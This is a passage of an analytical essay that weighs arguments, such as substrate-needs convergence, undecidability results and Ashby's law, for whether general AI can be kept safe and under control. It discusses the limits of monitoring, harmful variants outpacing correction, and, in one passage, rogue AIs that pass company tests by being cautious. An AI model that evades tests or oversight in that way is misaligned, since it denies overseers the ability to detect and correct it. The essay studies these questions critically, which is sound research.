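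An agent makes this harder because it runs a model repeatedly, feeding results back in, and this loop may never end. The preprint version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes forcing the agent into one of a small number of final states after a limited number of steps. With about 32 states, human specialists could examine each one. Melo and colleagues point out that this only makes alignment decidable, and that an AI guaranteed to stop could still be misaligned. They also leave the judge for others to write, although writing a perfect one would require already knowing which outputs are harmful.

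Still, their reply is correct as an answer to Alfonseca and colleagues, who dismiss formal verification because it works only for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, while a superintelligence would use a language in which one can write any program. Engineers have verified individual programs written in such languages, including the core of an operating system. This is possible because a proof about one program doesn't require a method that works for all of them. Alfonseca and colleagues also raise a more serious objection, that a superintelligence would take the whole state of the world as its input.

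Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues. He agrees that one fixed, finite system can in principle be checked, but thinks a general AI needs a guarantee that covers every finite configuration it might turn itself into. Here he applies Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. He also proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting guarantee, and that such a system is no longer general.

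The proof doesn't fully support the conclusion. Melo and colleagues mention a function that clips a network's output so that it always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the network keeps rewriting itself in ways nobody can foresee but has no access to the clipping function. We can still prove that its output will never exceed 1. This is much easier to guarantee than that a system won't harm people, but it shows that a guarantee can last while a system keeps changing, as long as the changes don't affect anything the proof depends on.

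Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI couldn't supervise the first, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that needed supervising. That is true of a supervisor that has to work everything out for itself, but a program that only checks finished proofs can be very simple.

### Two recent results about general AI

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. An accurate system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". A trusted system is one that people assume is accurate. A human-level system has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

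Suppose a system A is accurate, and a program queries A about whether the program itself always stops. If A answers yes, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A can't answer yes, because doing so would make the answer false. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that the program stops, even though A can never give that answer. Retraining A to handle this program doesn't help, because someone can write a new program that queries the retrained system.

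Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to checking whether a program enters harmful states, and to systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers. They require these probabilities to be within 0.25 of the true ones. Even with that margin, some program provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, but the system must decline to judge it.

This result depends on a definition of "human-level" that a single failure violates, so it doesn't prove that capable AI must be untrustworthy. An AI could design safe bridges, cure diseases and prove most of the theorems people care about, and still fail the definition by answering "don't know" about a program written to contradict it. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result concerns worst cases and that such a system could solve a vast number of interesting problems. People would also want a cautious checker to answer "don't know" about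 such a program.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) claims a mathematical proof that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI. The claimed proof is based on undecidability, which does not establish inevitability without another premise. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens a safe only if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the program will never open the safe, even if no one ever proves the conjecture. Similarly, an AI could behave well forever even if no one could certify that it would.

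They suggest accepting misalignment and having many AI agents with different aims keep one another in check. To explore this, they had language models debate ten ethical questions and found that open models changed their stated opinions more readily than proprietary ones. This result is evidence about how easily the models could be swayed, but not about whether the theorem is true.

### How a controller loses information

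All these theorems treat an AI as a mathematical object. A proof that a program never sends the command to open a valve doesn't show that the valve won't leak. For substrate-needs convergence, the limits on controlling effects in the physical world matter more. Such control takes the five steps that Ellen and Petillo describe. Suppose an AI runs a chip factory and has to keep its waste water safe for the people downstream.

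| Step | What the AI does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Samples the river at a few points every hour | Brief leaks, and chemicals for which it has no sensor |
| Modelling | Turns the readings into a description of the river | Anything the description leaves out, such as how a rare insect feeds |
| Simulating | Predicts the state of the river next month | Small errors that grow, and events the model doesn't include |
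| Comparing | Checks the prediction against a limit for each chemical | Harm that no limit covers, such as two permitted chemicals reacting |
| Correcting | Closes valves or changes the manufacturing process | Damage already done, and side effects of the correction |

The *data-processing inequality*, a result in information theory, implies that a later processing step can't recover information that an earlier step lost, unless it has another source. For example, even an excellent simulation can't reveal a chemical that left no trace in the readings. The AI can take more samples, and because the loop repeats, it has many chances to notice a persistent problem. But it could indefinitely miss a problem that never shows up in its measurements.

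Still, a system can be controlled without complete information about it. An autopilot keeps an aircraft level without measuring the positions of individual air molecules, because the task doesn't require them. Limits on sensing and modelling become dangerous only when the missing information determines whether the outcome is safe.

### Ashby's law

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, worked out in the 1950s how much variation a controller can remove. His *law of requisite variety* counts the different disturbances that may occur, the different responses available to the controller, and the different outcomes that result. It assumes that if the controller's response stays the same, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The number of outcomes is then at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. In bits, where n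 bits means 2ⁿ possibilities, this becomes

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

With 10 bits of disturbance and 6 bits of control, there are 1,024 possible disturbances and 64 possible responses. However the controller matches responses to disturbances, it must use at least one response for 16 or more disturbances, because 1,024 divided by 64 is 16. By assumption, each of those disturbances leads to a different outcome, so at least 16 outcomes, or 4 bits of variation, remain possible.

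Whether the 4-bit shortfall matters depends on how many outcomes are safe. If the outcomes are room temperatures and the remaining 16 lie between 20.0 and 21.5 °C, the shortfall is harmless. But if only 8 outcomes are safe, each response can bring at most 8 disturbances to a safe outcome. All 64 responses together can then handle at most 512 disturbances, so at least half of all disturbances will lead to unsafe outcomes.

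The assumption can also fail in the controller's favour. If a thick wall makes 16 kinds of weather feel the same inside, the 1,024 disturbances amount to only 64, and 64 responses may be enough to produce a single outcome. Engineers often achieve safety passively, by reducing the effects of disturbances instead of responding to each one.

An AI is a small part of the world it affects, so it has fewer possible states than the world does. Ashby's law makes it very plausible that such an AI couldn't hold the world in one exact state, but people can live in an enormous number of states. Petillo's step 5 claims that preserving the AI's goals takes more control than any system can have. To establish this, someone would have to estimate how much variation the AI's parts produce, how much of it the AI can counter, and how much of the rest can remain without endangering people or the AI's original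 goals. Nobody has published such an estimate.

In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo says that the gap between necessary and possible control is a difference in kind, but leaves out the proof. When a reader asked for a link to one, a defender of the theory replied that people must understand the overall shape of the argument before the formal reasoning can help them. The defender did list what a proof would have to examine, including how the AI's parts must change to survive, how those changes alter what the parts do, and how the effects that selection acts on compare with the effects that the AI can detect, model, simulate, evaluate and correct. The list is sensible, but it doesn't supply the proof.

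One of Petillo's readers objected that a system need not operate at the limit of its abilities. An AI could use a few standard designs, grow slowly and leave wide safety margins to reduce the variation it has to control. Petillo assumes that control fails on the tasks that would require a superintelligence. He adds that greater intelligence doesn't solve the problem, because it requires more components, which interact in more ways that nobody can foresee. That would be decisive if each new component always created more control work than that component could do. But in human organisations, hiring an inspector can reduce the number of accidents, even though it sometimes makes things more complicated.

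### A gas and three orbiting bodies

Physics adds limits that no design can remove, such as noise in every sensor. Averaging n independent readings reduces random error in proportion to 1/√n, but it doesn't correct a sensor that always reads too low. Common mathematical models of noise also set no upper limit on its size, so an error large enough to defeat a constraint is always possible, however improbable. This rules out an absolute guarantee for any physical system, whether an AI or a bridge.

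Small errors average out in some systems but not in others. Petillo explains the difference with Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which "psychohistory" predicts the future of civilisation as physicists predict the behaviour of a gas. The molecules of a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out. In a litre of air, which contains more than 10²² molecules, random fluctuations change the pressure by only about one part in a hundred billion. Physicists can therefore predict the pressure extremely well without knowing anything about individual molecules.

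Petillo contrasts this with three bodies that orbit one another in space. Their equations of motion are simple, and a computer can easily simulate them, but in many arrangements a tiny error in the starting positions grows exponentially. If the initial error is δ₀, the error after a time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt),

where λ measures how fast errors grow. A prediction stops being useful when δ(t) reaches the largest error one can tolerate, Δ, which happens at about t = ln(Δ/δ₀)/λ. Because of the logarithm, better measurements help surprisingly little. If errors double every day, a thousandfold improvement in the sensors extends a reliable forecast by only ten days, and a millionfold improvement by twenty. A superintelligence would face the same equation.

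Petillo asks whether the world that an AI would have to control is more like the gas or the three bodies. The world contains examples of both, and even the gas has unpredictable molecules despite its predictable pressure. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the things people need, such as breathable air and a tolerable climate, behave more like the pressure or the molecules. Ellen has reason to doubt that errors would average out, because selection would repeatedly favour the ones that help machinery spread.

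Even where errors grow exponentially, they are more certain to prevent long-range prediction than to prevent control. The James Webb Space Telescope, for example, is in an orbit where small uncorrected errors grow until the telescope drifts away. Its operators measure where it is and fire its thrusters every few weeks, instead of trying to calculate one perfect path for the next twenty years. If the error grows by a factor G between corrections, and each correction brings it back to ε or less, it never exceeds Gε.

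Control theory makes the requirement precise in simple cases. If the error in a linear system doubles every day, the controller must receive more than one bit of information about it per day to keep it within bounds. If the system is unstable in many directions, the controller needs the sum of the rates that each requires. Ashby's law is similar but concerns totals instead of rates. The limits-of-control argument is therefore strongest for effects that nobody measures, that spread faster than anyone can respond, or that cannot be undone. The telescope's operators know which errors to look for, and a small error doesn't destroy the telescope before they can correct it. People controlling an AI would have neither advantage if its waste slowly damaged something that no sensor tracked.

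### From "no proof exists" to "no proof is possible"

Yampolskiy pointed out in 2020 that no one had proved that AI can be controlled. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) similarly found that no existing technique gives quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose AI. Both findings are about what people had achieved at the time.

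Yampolskiy adds that computer scientists normally make sure a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it. In effect, this puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that they can control a superintelligence before they build one. That burden is quite reasonable for a dangerous technology, though the claim about how scientists work is doubtful, since people have often attempted things without first proving them possible. A drug company, similarly, has to show that a new drug is safe enough before selling it. But if the company fails to show this, it doesn't follow that the drug is dangerous, still less that no safe drug for the same disease could exist.

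The step from "no proof exists" to "no proof is possible" is invalid for the same reason. Fermat's last theorem went unproved for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles found a proof. Yampolskiy himself quotes two people who warn against this step. Yudkowsky points out that calling a problem unsolvable is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single success would refute it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks early failures are weak evidence of difficulty unless they lead to a proof of impossibility.

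Gödel's incompleteness theorem does not by itself prove that no constraint on a general AI can be guaranteed to hold. Gumbau Mezquita uses the theorem to argue that in any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic, some true statements about an AI's safety have no proof. This is right, but it doesn't identify which AIs those statements are about. It would be a problem for developers only if the statements covered every general AI worth building. A stronger formal system may also prove statements that a weaker one can't, although there will be other true statements it can't prove.

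A proof that covered every general AI would have to define "general" and "safe" and specify how useful the AI has to be. Without a usefulness requirement, Melo and colleagues' filter would provide a counterexample, because if it replaced every output of a general AI with "no comment", the AI would do no harm through its outputs. Yampolskiy accepts that a program that only plays noughts and crosses can be fully verified, so the proof would also have to show where, between that program and a superintelligence, verification becomes impossible.

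He reports one argument that avoids these difficulties. Even if somebody proved an AI safe, another person could copy it, remove the safeguards and distribute the altered copy so widely that nobody could recall it. This is a good reason to doubt that a safe design would be enough to protect the world. But the altered copy is a different program, so its behaviour doesn't refute the proof about the original.

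Yampolskiy's own argument is that neither human nor AI control provides safety, because people may give contradictory or malicious orders, while an AI that makes the decisions leaves them without control. This argument works only if control is all or nothing. People could forbid an AI to do a few things, such as make pathogens or copy itself without permission, and leave everything else to its judgement. If those prohibitions held, people would give up most of their control but keep the part that matters most for safety.

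## Does either argument show the problem to be intractable on its own?

We can test whether either argument is sufficient on its own by dropping the other's premises and looking for a possible world in which the remaining premises are true but general AI stays safe. If even one such world is coherent, the remaining premises don't entail the conclusion, however unlikely or unlike ours that world is.

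### Limited control without selection

Suppose a general AI runs all of Earth's factories and wants to protect people. It replaces every part of its machinery on a fixed schedule and builds the new parts from a central plan, regardless of how well the old ones worked. No variant can last longer or spread faster than any other, so selection can't occur. Petillo's first two steps still hold. Sensors miss things, models leave things out, and every few years a factory releases a poison the AI didn't foresee. But the AI notices that people are falling ill, closes the factory and changes the plan. This can continue as long as the failures are rare and the AI can repair the damage.

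Ellen would object that such an AI couldn't be general, because an AI that keeps learning will change its parts differently in different places, and selection will follow. That may be right, but the conclusion would still depend on selection, which would then follow from Ellen's definition of general AI.

The AI in this world could also switch itself off as a last resort. Petillo, in a comment under his own essay, thinks this might fail where selection operates. If the AI had already spread across the world, a shutdown would give an immediate advantage to whichever parts were hardest to switch off. An AI still confined to a laboratory could stop itself much more easily.

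Without selection, there is also no reason to expect errors to favour machines over people. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, asks what it would take for anything to survive for ever, and imagines a robot with a rule against destroying itself. To cope with a changing world, the robot has to be able to rewrite its own rules, including that one. Eubanks argues from the halting problem that no general method can determine whether such robots will eventually destroy themselves. The limits of control therefore threaten an AI's own survival as well as its goal of protecting people, and we can't tell from those limits alone which will fail first.

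Undirected errors can still do harm. An AI's values can be modelled as a point on a line that moves one step at a time, with people safe until it is 100 steps from where it started. If every step goes the same way, the point gets there in 100 steps. If each step is equally likely to go either way, it takes 10,000 steps on average but is certain to get there eventually. So limited control may seem to lead to disaster even without selection, only more slowly.

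However, even imperfect correction greatly increases the time it takes to reach the danger line. If 60% of the steps go back towards the starting point and 40% go away from it, the average time is more than a billion billion steps. The AI needs to be right only somewhat more often than it is wrong, but it must keep a reliable record of its original values to know which direction leads back to them.

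### How small risks add up

A billion billion steps is still a finite number, and even a rare failure becomes certain in the long run if the risk never falls. If the chance of an irreversible failure is 0.1% every year, the chance of getting through 1,000 years without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of getting through 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000, and it keeps falling towards zero as the period gets longer.

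The cryptographer Hellman, in *Nuclear War*, makes this point about nuclear deterrence by comparing it to Russian roulette. Someone who plays every day with one bullet in 600 chambers can expect to live a hundred times as long as someone who plays with the usual six, and may last for years. But the smaller risk only delays the player's death, and Hellman concludes that the only way to survive is to put down the gun.

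His reasoning depends on the risk staying the same. Suppose instead that the yearly risk is 0.1% in the first century and halves every century after that. The chance of getting through a century without a failure is then about 90% for the first, 95% for the second and 98% for the third. It approaches 100% so quickly that the chance of getting through all of them never falls below about 82%. This AI will probably never fail, even though it could fail in any year.

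To state the general condition, let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the risks of irreversible failure in successive years. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving for ever is

P = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

If every yearly risk is below 1, P is above zero exactly when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite. This also holds without independence if each r is the risk for an AI that has survived until then. When the risks are small, P is roughly e to the power of minus that sum. In the example, the sum is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2, so P is roughly e^(−0.2), or about 0.82.

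Eubanks calls sequences that leave some chance of lasting for ever "survivable". For a sequence to be survivable, the risk has to approach zero quickly enough. For example, if the risk in year t is 1/(1000 + t), it starts at about 0.1% and falls every year, but the chance of surviving T years is 1000/(1000 + T). That chance is 50% after 1,000 years and 10% after 9,000, and it tends to zero.

People have had the same dispute about nuclear war. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) recalls that in 1960 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, later calculated that if the risk is 1% this year and falls by a fifth each year, the total risk for all time is only about 5%. The article also rejects the comparison with a coin toss, because one crisis can change the odds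 of the next. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had come so close in 1962. But according to *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a society's responses can have lasting bad effects as well as good ones on the risks it faces later.

Nobody knows whether the yearly risk from a general AI would fall. In a world without selection, there is some reason to expect a fall, since the AI can learn from each failure it repairs. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) describes two further ways technological development can reduce risk where dangerous technology already exists. It can bring forward technical solutions and make people rich enough to spend more on safety. But the paper is about technology in general, and an AI that keeps inventing things may also keep introducing new kinds of failure. The limits-of-control argument doesn't establish which effect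 would be larger, so it doesn't show whether the sum of the yearly risks is finite.

### Keeping backups

An AI could also deliberately reduce the risk by keeping spare copies of anything important. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, work out how many it would need. Suppose the AI stores its original values in separate archives, each with a 10% chance of being lost in any year, and replaces lost archives by copying the remaining ones. With N archives, the chance of losing them all in one year is 0.1ᴺ. If N stays the same, the AI is certain to lose its values eventually, however large N is.

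But Sandberg and Armstrong prove that N needs to grow only with the logarithm of time. If the AI starts with one archive and adds another in years 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it will have only ten archives after 1,000 years, and the record of its values will have about an 88% chance of lasting for ever. The AI could check the archives to see what its values used to be, but they wouldn't make its machinery follow those values.

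The calculation also assumes that the archives fail independently. If there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of an event that destroys them all, adding archives can't reduce the yearly risk below that. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared risks to dominate in practice. One of their examples is an error in the system that detects and replaces lost copies.

The same problem affects safeguards. One of Petillo's readers suggested that a superintelligence could protect its values with a hundred layers of defence, so that if one failed, the other ninety-nine would raise the alarm. Without selection, this might work very well, because three independent safeguards that each miss one fault in a thousand will together miss only one in a billion. But selection could make their failures less independent, because a variant that gets past one safeguard can spread, and its copies then have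 many chances to get past the next.

### Selection with enough control

Now suppose that selection is at work and control is good enough. The AI's factories learn in different places, so new variants keep appearing, and a variant that hoards spare parts has an advantage. But the AI compares every factory with its original goals and resets the harmful ones before they can spread. Selection continues, but the AI keeps correcting its effects, so the goals stay intact. For this to work, the AI has to find each harmful variant in time, but it doesn't have to predict every variant or remove the harmless ones.

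People have occasionally controlled something that evolves. The smallpox virus evolved like any other virus, but by 1977 health workers had traced and broken every chain of natural infection. It helped that smallpox causes an obvious rash and infects only humans. Nobody has eradicated influenza, which can spread before its symptoms appear and also lives in birds. Both viruses evolve, but smallpox was much easier to track.

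One commenter on *The Control Problem* imagined a rather similar world. The commenter agreed that people would probably struggle to contain an increasingly intelligent AI, but thought the most likely outcome was a single AI with a decisive advantage over everyone else. The commenter was therefore working on how to make such an AI keep steering the world towards good outcomes, and disagreed with Ellen's claim that whatever a general AI does will tend to select for the conditions its hardware needs.

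In Petillo's sixth step, goals that serve the parts' own needs gradually replace all others. This is believable only if nothing can stop the replacement, which step 5 is supposed to establish, so the sixth step does not rule this world out on its own. If we kept it as a separate premise, the evolution argument would hardly need the limits of control, because the premise already includes the claim that the original goals lose.

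Petillo seems to accept this, since he was the defender who agreed with a sceptical reader about step 5. He wrote that if that step is false, "the rest of the argument, including the conclusion, does not hold". He distinguished it from the first two steps, which claim only that problems of control exist. Step 5 claims that they are large enough to start a process in which problems accumulate. This concession is important because the first two steps are easy to believe, and readers who accept them may not notice how much stronger the fifth is.

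He also gave two reasons for doubting that a superintelligence could manage its parts as well as engineers manage complicated systems today. First, it would be shaping the course of world events, which is a much larger task. Second, it wouldn't depend on the living world. People also get caught up in technologies whose effects nobody likes, but they have a reason to look ahead because a collapse would hurt them, whereas an AI in the same position would destroy humanity without destroying itself.

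The first reason is about how hard control would be, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. The second is about motive, and Petillo's scenario begins with an AI that already wants to protect people. Dependence on nature might help that motive last, but then the worry is that something will erode it, and that is the evolution argument. So the second reason can't support the limits-of-control argument by itself.

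In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo also compares harmful variants to cancer cells, most of which the immune system suppresses. An AI might suppress harmful variants better than an immune system suppresses cancer because it is intelligent, or worse because it is larger and more complicated and because variants that promote growth can, unlike cancer, help the whole system survive. Petillo leaves this question open. Someone would have to answer it to show that failure is *likely*, and the existence of selection isn't enough to do so.

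### Which conclusion, and by which route?

Neither argument alone therefore rules out general AI staying safe. But people who call safety intractable may mean something weaker than Petillo's conclusion, and some conclusions require only one of the arguments, or neither.

| Conclusion | Limits of control alone | Evolution alone | Neither argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has proved general AI safe | Not needed | Not needed | Enough that no proof exists yet |
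| Nobody can guarantee its safety | Enough, if a guarantee must exclude every possible failure | Not enough, because a good enough controller could remove every harmful variant | No clear route |
| It will probably fail | Enough only with evidence that the risks add up | Enough only with evidence that control will fall short | Possible, if people are likely to build an unaligned AI |
| It will certainly fail | Enough only if some risk never falls and time is unlimited | Not enough, for the same reason as above | No clear route |

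Yampolskiy rejects partial safety, so he can stop at the second conclusion. In the world without selection, an irreversible failure is always possible, which rules out any guarantee that none will occur. The limits-of-control argument is therefore sufficient on its own, but only by a standard of safety that no bridge or aircraft meets either.

A guarantee could instead be that the risk will stay below some ceiling. Limited control doesn't rule this out. In the example where the yearly risk halves every century, the AI has only limited control, but its total risk is about 18%. That would be a terrible risk to take with humanity, but if the yearly risk started a hundred times lower, the total would be only about 0.2%. To rule out every such ceiling, Ellen would have to show that nobody could ever have good reason to believe the yearly risks were that low.

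There are more alternative arguments for the conclusion that failure is likely than for any of the other conclusions. One is Petillo's point that an unaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone anyway. Petillo uses "aligned AI" to mean a superintelligence that nobody misuses and that won't kill everyone if his theory is false.

His essay lists four things that have to go well before the theory even matters:

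1. Developers need a reliable way to give a superintelligence its goals.
2. They need a way to choose goals whose results they would accept.
3. They have to choose goals that are acceptable to humanity as a whole, and not just to themselves.
4. People have to use the safe systems, and nobody may replace them with unsafe ones.

Substrate-needs convergence adds a fifth requirement, that a safe system remain safe at scale and over the long term. If, for illustration, each of the first four requirements had an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 41%. Failure would then be more likely than success even without the fifth.

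In a separate comment, Petillo describes another possible route, in which AI companies that fear a public backlash test their models and remove the ones that misbehave. Clumsy rogue AIs are the easiest to catch, so only the most cautious and intelligent ones pass, and further tests of the same kind select for the most dangerous. This selection is among whole AIs and doesn't depend on what their hardware needs. Control is also imperfect in this route, but because companies do the bare minimum, not because of any limit on what is possible.

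Hendrycks expects a similar route, in which competition keeps people from using the control they have. These routes may be better reasons for alarm than either argument, since they don't require centuries of drift. But they don't show that the problem is intractable, because better methods, stricter testing or less competition could in principle block them.

The fourth conclusion does follow from the limits of control alone if we allow unlimited time. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that a finite being always runs some risk of destruction by a random fluctuation, such as your head spontaneously tunneling away from your body. If some risk that could kill everyone never falls below a fixed level, disaster is certain eventually. This reasoning doesn't use selection, so not every proof of certain failure needs both arguments. But it also applies to humanity without AI, so it gives no reason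 to avoid building AI.

Defenders of substrate-needs convergence mean something stronger. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of essays on the theory, it is impossible in principle to build a self-sufficient AI that is compatible with biological life, and the only way to be safe from general AI is not to build it. A constant risk would have to be about 0.9% a year, nine times the rate in the first example, to give even a 99% chance of failure within Landry's 500 years. The limits-of-control argument doesn't provide a yearly rate. In Petillo's chain, only selection explains why the yearly risk would rise.

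## Do the two arguments together show the problem to be intractable?

Even if a general AI has only limited control over its parts and selection acts among them, its original goals could survive if it removed harmful variants faster than they spread. Petillo's fifth step is the claim that no AI could keep this up, and the two arguments lead to his conclusion only if that claim is true.

### What step 5 claims

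Petillo writes that the control an AI would need to preserve its goal-directed subsystems against selection is "strictly greater" than the most control available to "any system of any type". This claim covers designs nobody has thought of yet, so if it is true, better engineering would not help.

The limits of control ensure that some effects go uncorrected. Selection then accumulates the ones that help parts last or multiply. In the discussion under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a defender of the theory said that to deny that small errors build up into disaster, a sceptic would have to show either that nothing selects for errors that make the world less safe for people, or that the AI can detect and correct such errors comprehensively and fast enough.

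The defender's example was the Boeing 737 Max that lost a door panel in flight because somebody hadn't fitted the bolts, even after two fatal crashes had made everyone more careful. Somebody has to decide what a control model leaves out, and adding more layers of control doesn't guarantee that they decide correctly. The accident is a good example of the limits of control, but it doesn't involve selection, because one aircraft's missing bolts don't make other aircraft lose theirs. It would involve selection too if crews who skipped the inspection finished sooner and managers told other crews to copy them.

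Petillo thinks sceptics have the wrong kind of error in mind. Engineers have mostly stopped jets from crashing, but they have put much less effort into controlling how jet travel changes society, and those changes affect the jets that people build next. An AI that shaped world events would have to predict these wider effects of its actions, including how they would change the AI itself.

That is harder than keeping an aircraft in the air, but a lack of effort isn't evidence that effort would fail. Chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators damaged the ozone layer without anyone intending it. Once scientists discovered the damage, governments restricted those chemicals, and the ozone layer began to recover. People had a reason to act because they needed the ozone layer, and an AI that still wanted to protect people would have a reason too.

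How much control is necessary also depends on the goal. Mueller and Snell (2026) complain that even people who write at length about losing control of AI rarely define control. They base their own definition on the "setting and getting of goals". By this definition, an AI can control its factories without tracking most of what happens inside them, much as an autopilot can fly a plane without tracking individual air molecules.

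### A race between spread and removal

A simple model shows what step 5 would have to establish. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a share x of an AI's parts carry a harmful variant. In each cycle of replacement, the variant newly arises in a proportion m of the other parts. It has a growth advantage s over them, and the AI removes it at a rate c. In each cycle, x then changes by

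m(1 − x) + (s − c)x(1 − x).

The first term covers new cases, and the second covers the variant's spread after removals. The factor 1 − x slows the spread as fewer parts remain for the variant to take over.

| New cases per cycle (m) | Advantage (s) | Removal (c) | What happens to the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3% | 5% | Stays near 0.005% of parts |
| 1 in a million | 3% | 3% | Reaches half in about 693,000 cycles |
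| 1 in a million | 3% | 1% | Reaches half in about 500 cycles |
| 1 in a billion | 3% | 1% | Reaches half in about 850 cycles |
| 1 in a hundred | 3% | 5% | Levels off at half |

In the first row, the AI removes only 5% of the harmful parts in each cycle and still keeps the variant extremely rare, so imperfect control can be enough. But if it removes only 1%, the variant spreads to half the machinery in about 500 cycles, or about 42 years with monthly replacement.

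Preventing new cases helps much less than removing existing ones. Making new cases a thousand times rarer, as in the fourth row, only delays the takeover from about 500 cycles to about 850. This supports Ellen's view that careful manufacturing and exact copying would not be enough.

The last row shows that harmful variants can also be dangerous in combination, even when each kind is rare. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, each as rare and as easy to remove as the one in the first row. Each kind would occupy only 0.005% of the machinery, but together they would occupy half of it, so an AI could keep every kind rare and still fail to protect the machinery.

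Variants also differ in how easy they are to find. If the AI removes 999 kinds quickly and one kind slowly, that one can spread while the others stay rare, so the AI's average rate of removal is a poor guide to whether variants will spread. This is the best reason to think the two arguments are stronger together. The limits of control make it likely that the AI will miss some kinds of variant, and selection then spreads those kinds through the machinery.

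However, s and c can both change. As a variant spreads, the AI has more chances to notice it and can study how it works. If removal rises to 5% when the variant has reached half of the parts, the variant's share will fall to 1% in about 230 cycles. Whether people survive until then depends on how much damage the variant has done and whether that damage is reversible. For step 5 to hold, every possible AI of the relevant kind must face a harmful variant, or a collection of them, that spreads faster than the AI removes it for long enough to do irreparable harm.

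One reader proposed a design that might keep removal high. The AI would consist of 100 "shards", and only one would learn at a time. When that shard proposed an action, the other 99 would have to approve it, and they would delete the shard if its values seemed to have changed. This would protect the 99 from whatever corrupted the learning shard. But shards that never learned would gradually understand less about the plans they had to judge, and letting them learn would remove that protection.

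Landry's original argument allows for no errors. As *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* retells it, a new kind of machine could get through one momentary pinhole in the barrier around the living world, multiply and consume everything behind it. In the model, a pinhole means only that m is greater than zero. A pinhole is fatal only if the AI also cannot remove what gets through. That may be true if nobody controls the far side of the barrier, but in Petillo's scenario an AI that wants to protect people works on both sides.

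Landry compared an aligned superintelligence to a nuclear bomb trying to contain its own explosion because it "wants to". The comparison is fair only if harmful variants already multiply faster than they are corrected, which is what Landry has to prove. Nuclear fission can also be controlled. A chain reaction grows only if each fission causes, on average, more than one other, and reactor operators use control rods to absorb some of the neutrons and keep the average at one.

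### Do interactions outgrow control?

Petillo gives a reason to expect correction to fall behind. He distinguishes the environment, the AI and the AI's control system, each much smaller than the one before. He thinks the extra components that come with greater intelligence add to the control system's burden faster than to its capacity. A defender of the theory adds that the number of possible interactions between components grows exponentially with the number of components.

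The simplest interactions are between pairs of parts. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs, and a system of 10,000 has 49,995,000. If the parts split the monitoring of these pairs equally, each has to monitor about 50 pairs in the smaller system and about 5,000 in the larger one. Control would then become harder as the system grows, even though a larger system has more parts to do the monitoring.

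But engineers rarely connect everything to everything else. Suppose they divide the 10,000 parts into 100 modules of 100 parts each, and the modules interact only as wholes. There are 4,950 pairs of parts inside each module and 4,950 pairs of modules, for a total of about 500,000 pairs. That is about 50 per part, the same as in the smaller system, so the larger system is no harder to watch per part. Engineers could do the same at the next level by combining 100 such systems into one with a million parts.

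The word "exponentially" is accurate if we count groups of every size instead of just pairs. A system of 100 parts has about 10³⁰ groups, too many for anyone to check. Yet people routinely operate machines with far more than 100 parts, so control can't require checking every group.

Using modules does not completely remove the worry, because factories that exchange no messages may still share a river, a power grid and the air. Ellen emphasises that selection works through every physical effect, whether or not a designer has listed it as a connection. Selection will favour a variant that gains by using an unlisted connection. The AI would therefore have to design its modules to be separate and then keep them separate. The calculation shows only that size by itself does not make control impossible.

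*Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes several difficulties in controlling AI. Adding technical controls can make a system more complex, and so harder to control. Connections between systems make it difficult to control them all from a single point. An AI that keeps learning may change faster than its controllers can react. This last difficulty is serious for human controllers, but a superintelligence controlling itself could think as fast as its hardware allowed. It would still have to wait for events in the physical world, for example to see whether a chemical harms people.

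Petillo puts the scaling claim into a formula:

y = xᵃ − xᵇ

Here x is the AI's capability, and y is its effect on the world, where positive is good. The exponent a describes how quickly control grows with capability, and b describes how quickly the things that need controlling grow. If b is greater than a, y is positive only when x is less than 1. With a = 1 and b = 2, for example, an AI with x = 0.5 has an effect of 0.25, while one with x = 3 has an effect of −6.

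The formula makes the disagreement easier to see, but it leaves out that the two terms can start at different sizes. If control begins with a thousandfold lead, so that y = 1000x − x², the effect remains positive until x reaches 1,000. Galileo noticed a similar limit for animals. An animal's weight grows roughly with the cube of its height, while the strength of its legs grows only with the square. So there must be a largest possible land animal, but it could still be as big as an elephant. Even if complexity grows faster than control, an AI could do a great deal of good before it reached the limit.

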